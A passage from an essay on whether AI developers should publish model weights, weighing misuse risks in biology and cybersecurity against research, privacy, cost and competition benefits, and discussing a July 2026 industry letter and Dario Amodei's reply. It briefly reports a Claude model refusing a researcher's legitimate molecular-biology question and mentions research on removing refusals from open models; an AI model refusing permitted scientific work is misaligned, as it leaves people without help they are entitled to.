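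This is a good argument against blocking models that already exist, because people will find copies, but it is less convincing against withholding new weights. Both of his examples concern products already on sale, whereas nobody can smuggle a file that has never left the developer's servers. Also, most people who would look for alternatives are ordinary users, and their moving to a less supervised service doesn't by itself give a terrorist a stronger model.

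Gomes would rather put the controls in hardware, with chips that can verify what they are running and limits on computing for unverified work. He wants an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This system could in principle let developers publish weights widely while still restricting dangerous uses. He accepts that it would have to deal with older chips, verification at very large scale and threats to civil liberties. Smaller models that run on ordinary computers would be especially hard to cover.

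### What people gain from open weights

Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside. Much of the research on removing and strengthening refusals depended on models that anyone could download. Kapoor and colleagues add that some research also needs the training data.

Open models can also help scientists whom closed models turn away. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher asking several models how to remove human cells from patients' samples to study the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer because of its biosecurity safeguards. An expert molecular biologist gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro 85% for its answer, which took under four minutes and cost five cents. Claude Opus 5's answer scored 75% and cost $2.15. One grader's scores on one question aren't enough to show which model is better, but the researcher got good answers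 from unmodified open-weight models after the newest Claude model refused.

Privacy is another reason to use open models. A hospital or bank can run one on its own machines and fine-tune it on confidential records without sending those records to anyone. People can also adapt an open model to a language that its developer neglected.

Open weights lower costs and increase competition because a new company can build on an existing model instead of training its own. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and frontier models now cost far more to train. Several companies can also host the same open model and compete on price.

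Competition matters for political reasons as well as economic ones. If a few companies controlled all the capable models, they would decide what billions of people could use AI to do, and governments could pressure them to change the rules. Many products would also share the same faults. Gomes, who is particularly concerned about poorer countries, cites research that found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that the United States and China have nearly as many regions with AI chips as the rest of the world combined. A country that can't train its own model can still download an open one and run it under its own laws.

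Open weights only partly solve this problem. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce concentration among chipmakers and providers of computing power. A country that depends on free models also depends on foreign companies continuing to publish them. NTI (2026) observed in the spring that Alibaba might be moving towards closed releases to focus on profit. The company later resumed publishing its best models, but it had no obligation to do so.

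### Weighing the harm against the benefits

Let H be the cost of a serious attack, p the probability that an early release causes one that would not otherwise have happened, and B the benefit people lose if the developer waits. On the simplest view, waiting is worthwhile if

p × H > B

Suppose that delaying a model's release by several months costs users $10 billion. If the delay might prevent a pandemic that would cost $5 trillion, it is worthwhile when the chance of preventing it is more than 0.2%, or one in 500. For a cyberattack that would cost $50 billion, the chance has to be more than 20%. These numbers are made up, but they show why reasonable people can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Someone who is mainly worried about pandemics will want to withhold it even if misuse is very unlikely, and no trial with 153 participants could rule out a risk of one in 500.

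Both sides tend to exaggerate the effects of withholding a model. Other open models will usually catch up, so withholding one model delays the harm and the benefits rather than preventing them. Users lose only what the new model would have added to existing open models during the delay, not the whole value of open AI.

Even that smaller figure is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models. They cite estimates that open science adds €65 billion to €95 billion a year to the EU's economy and that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Both estimates cover much more than AI models, so they support openness in general but help little in deciding whether to publish a particular model.

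### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The dispute became very public in July 2026. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a much lower price, and US officials were considering action against Chinese open models. Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 25 companies and organisations published on July 24, urged the government to avoid "premature restrictions". The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not signed, and he explained his position on July 27.

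The two sides agree on more than the coverage suggested. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agrees that, at least for some uses, open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition. Both sides want targeted rules against improper distillation.

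Amodei also opposes a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. He says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. It could do that with a secret model. He also worries about misuse by attackers, but he points out that they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on businesses would not stop them.

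The two sides disagree about safety. The signatories argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably strong models. They expect open models to become safer because many more people can examine them, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, as happened with open-source software. They also warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

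Amodei denies that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing, because users of that software have good reason to install a fix for a flaw, while people who want to misuse an open model can keep using the old version after someone publishes a better safeguard.

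The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. Waiting for demonstrated harm may be acceptable with fraud, where the damage builds up gradually and governments can respond, but in biology the first clear demonstration could be an epidemic. A weakness of Amodei's proposal, which he acknowledges, is that the tests would have to be global, so China would have to take part.

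### Cyber defence and biology

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much the same skill, so a model that finds a flaw for a criminal can also find it for the software's owner, who can fix it. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them, but the defender can search first and knows the system better.

The outcome also depends on work that AI doesn't speed up, such as installing fixes. Suppose attackers and defenders discover a flaw on the same day, and the attackers take ten days to build an attack while the defenders take ten days to write a fix. If installing the fix then takes two days for a browser and 90 for a water company, the browser's users are exposed for two days and the water company for 90. If a model cuts each side's ten days to one, these periods of exposure stay the same, because installation takes as long as before. But if the model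 also helps both sides find five times as many flaws, the water company is exposed to five times as many attacks.

Giving the defenders the model 30 days early would protect the browser's users completely and cut the water company's exposure to about 60 days. In this example, defenders benefit more from having the model first than from having it at the same time as attackers. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders this kind of head start without publishing any weights. But an open model may be better for companies that are left out of such a scheme or can't send their code to an outside provider.

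The balance looks worse for defenders in biology. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. Open models could help design vaccines and treatments, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute them.

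For now, biological attackers also face slow steps. Very few of Hong's participants finished, despite having a good laboratory and eight weeks. If better models or automated laboratories remove that obstacle, attacks would get faster, but defence might not. This is a good reason to treat a model's biological abilities separately from its hacking abilities, and to be more cautious about releasing the biological ones.

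### Commercial interests

Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, so it gains when more organisations run their own. Microsoft rents out computing power and Hugging Face distributes models. Other signatories, including Meta and Mistral, have published weights themselves. Several of Kapoor's co-authors also worked for companies with a stake in open models, though they wrote that their views didn't necessarily reflect their employers'.

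Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if free competitors disappeared. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei admits that a ban on open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal. He does support limits on chip sales and distillation, which could also help Anthropic because they would slow its Chinese rivals. Nvidia would lose customers if chip sales were limited.

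A company's interests don't always predict its position. Google and OpenAI sell closed models in competition with Anthropic, yet both signed the letter after initially staying out. They may have signed out of conviction or to avoid the criticism that Anthropic was getting. Whether the arguments about vaccines and software updates are sound doesn't depend on who makes them.

### Between open and closed

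Many people in the debate want something between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a model's openness depends on how dangerous it is and how well its developer has shown that the risks are under control. Weak models would stay freely available, preserving most of the benefits for students, small companies and ordinary research. Agreeing on the tiers is difficult. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and several developers' release policies still differ in what they test.

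Delaying a release gives defenders time and only makes users wait. The right delay depends on the danger. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was long enough for a browser with weekly updates, but not for a water company that needs three months to update its systems. A developer could instead wait until someone else publishes an equally strong model, since its own release would then add little danger. If every developer followed that rule, nobody would release first. More likely, somebody would break it, and the most cautious companies would lose customers to the least cautious one. A common waiting period would be fairer, but it would need cooperation between American and Chinese companies.

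Vetted access to weights is most useful for research. A developer could give copies to a small number of universities and safety institutes under strict security rules. If each of 20 recipients independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 2%, compared with 63% for 1,000 recipients. A leak would still be permanent, so for the most dangerous models the developer could keep the weights on its own machines and let researchers examine and fine-tune them there.

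This would allow much of the safety research that now depends on open models, but it would do little for privacy, price or competition. The developer would also choose who gets access, and might be tempted to exclude its critics. An independent body could make those choices instead, under published rules and with a right of appeal.
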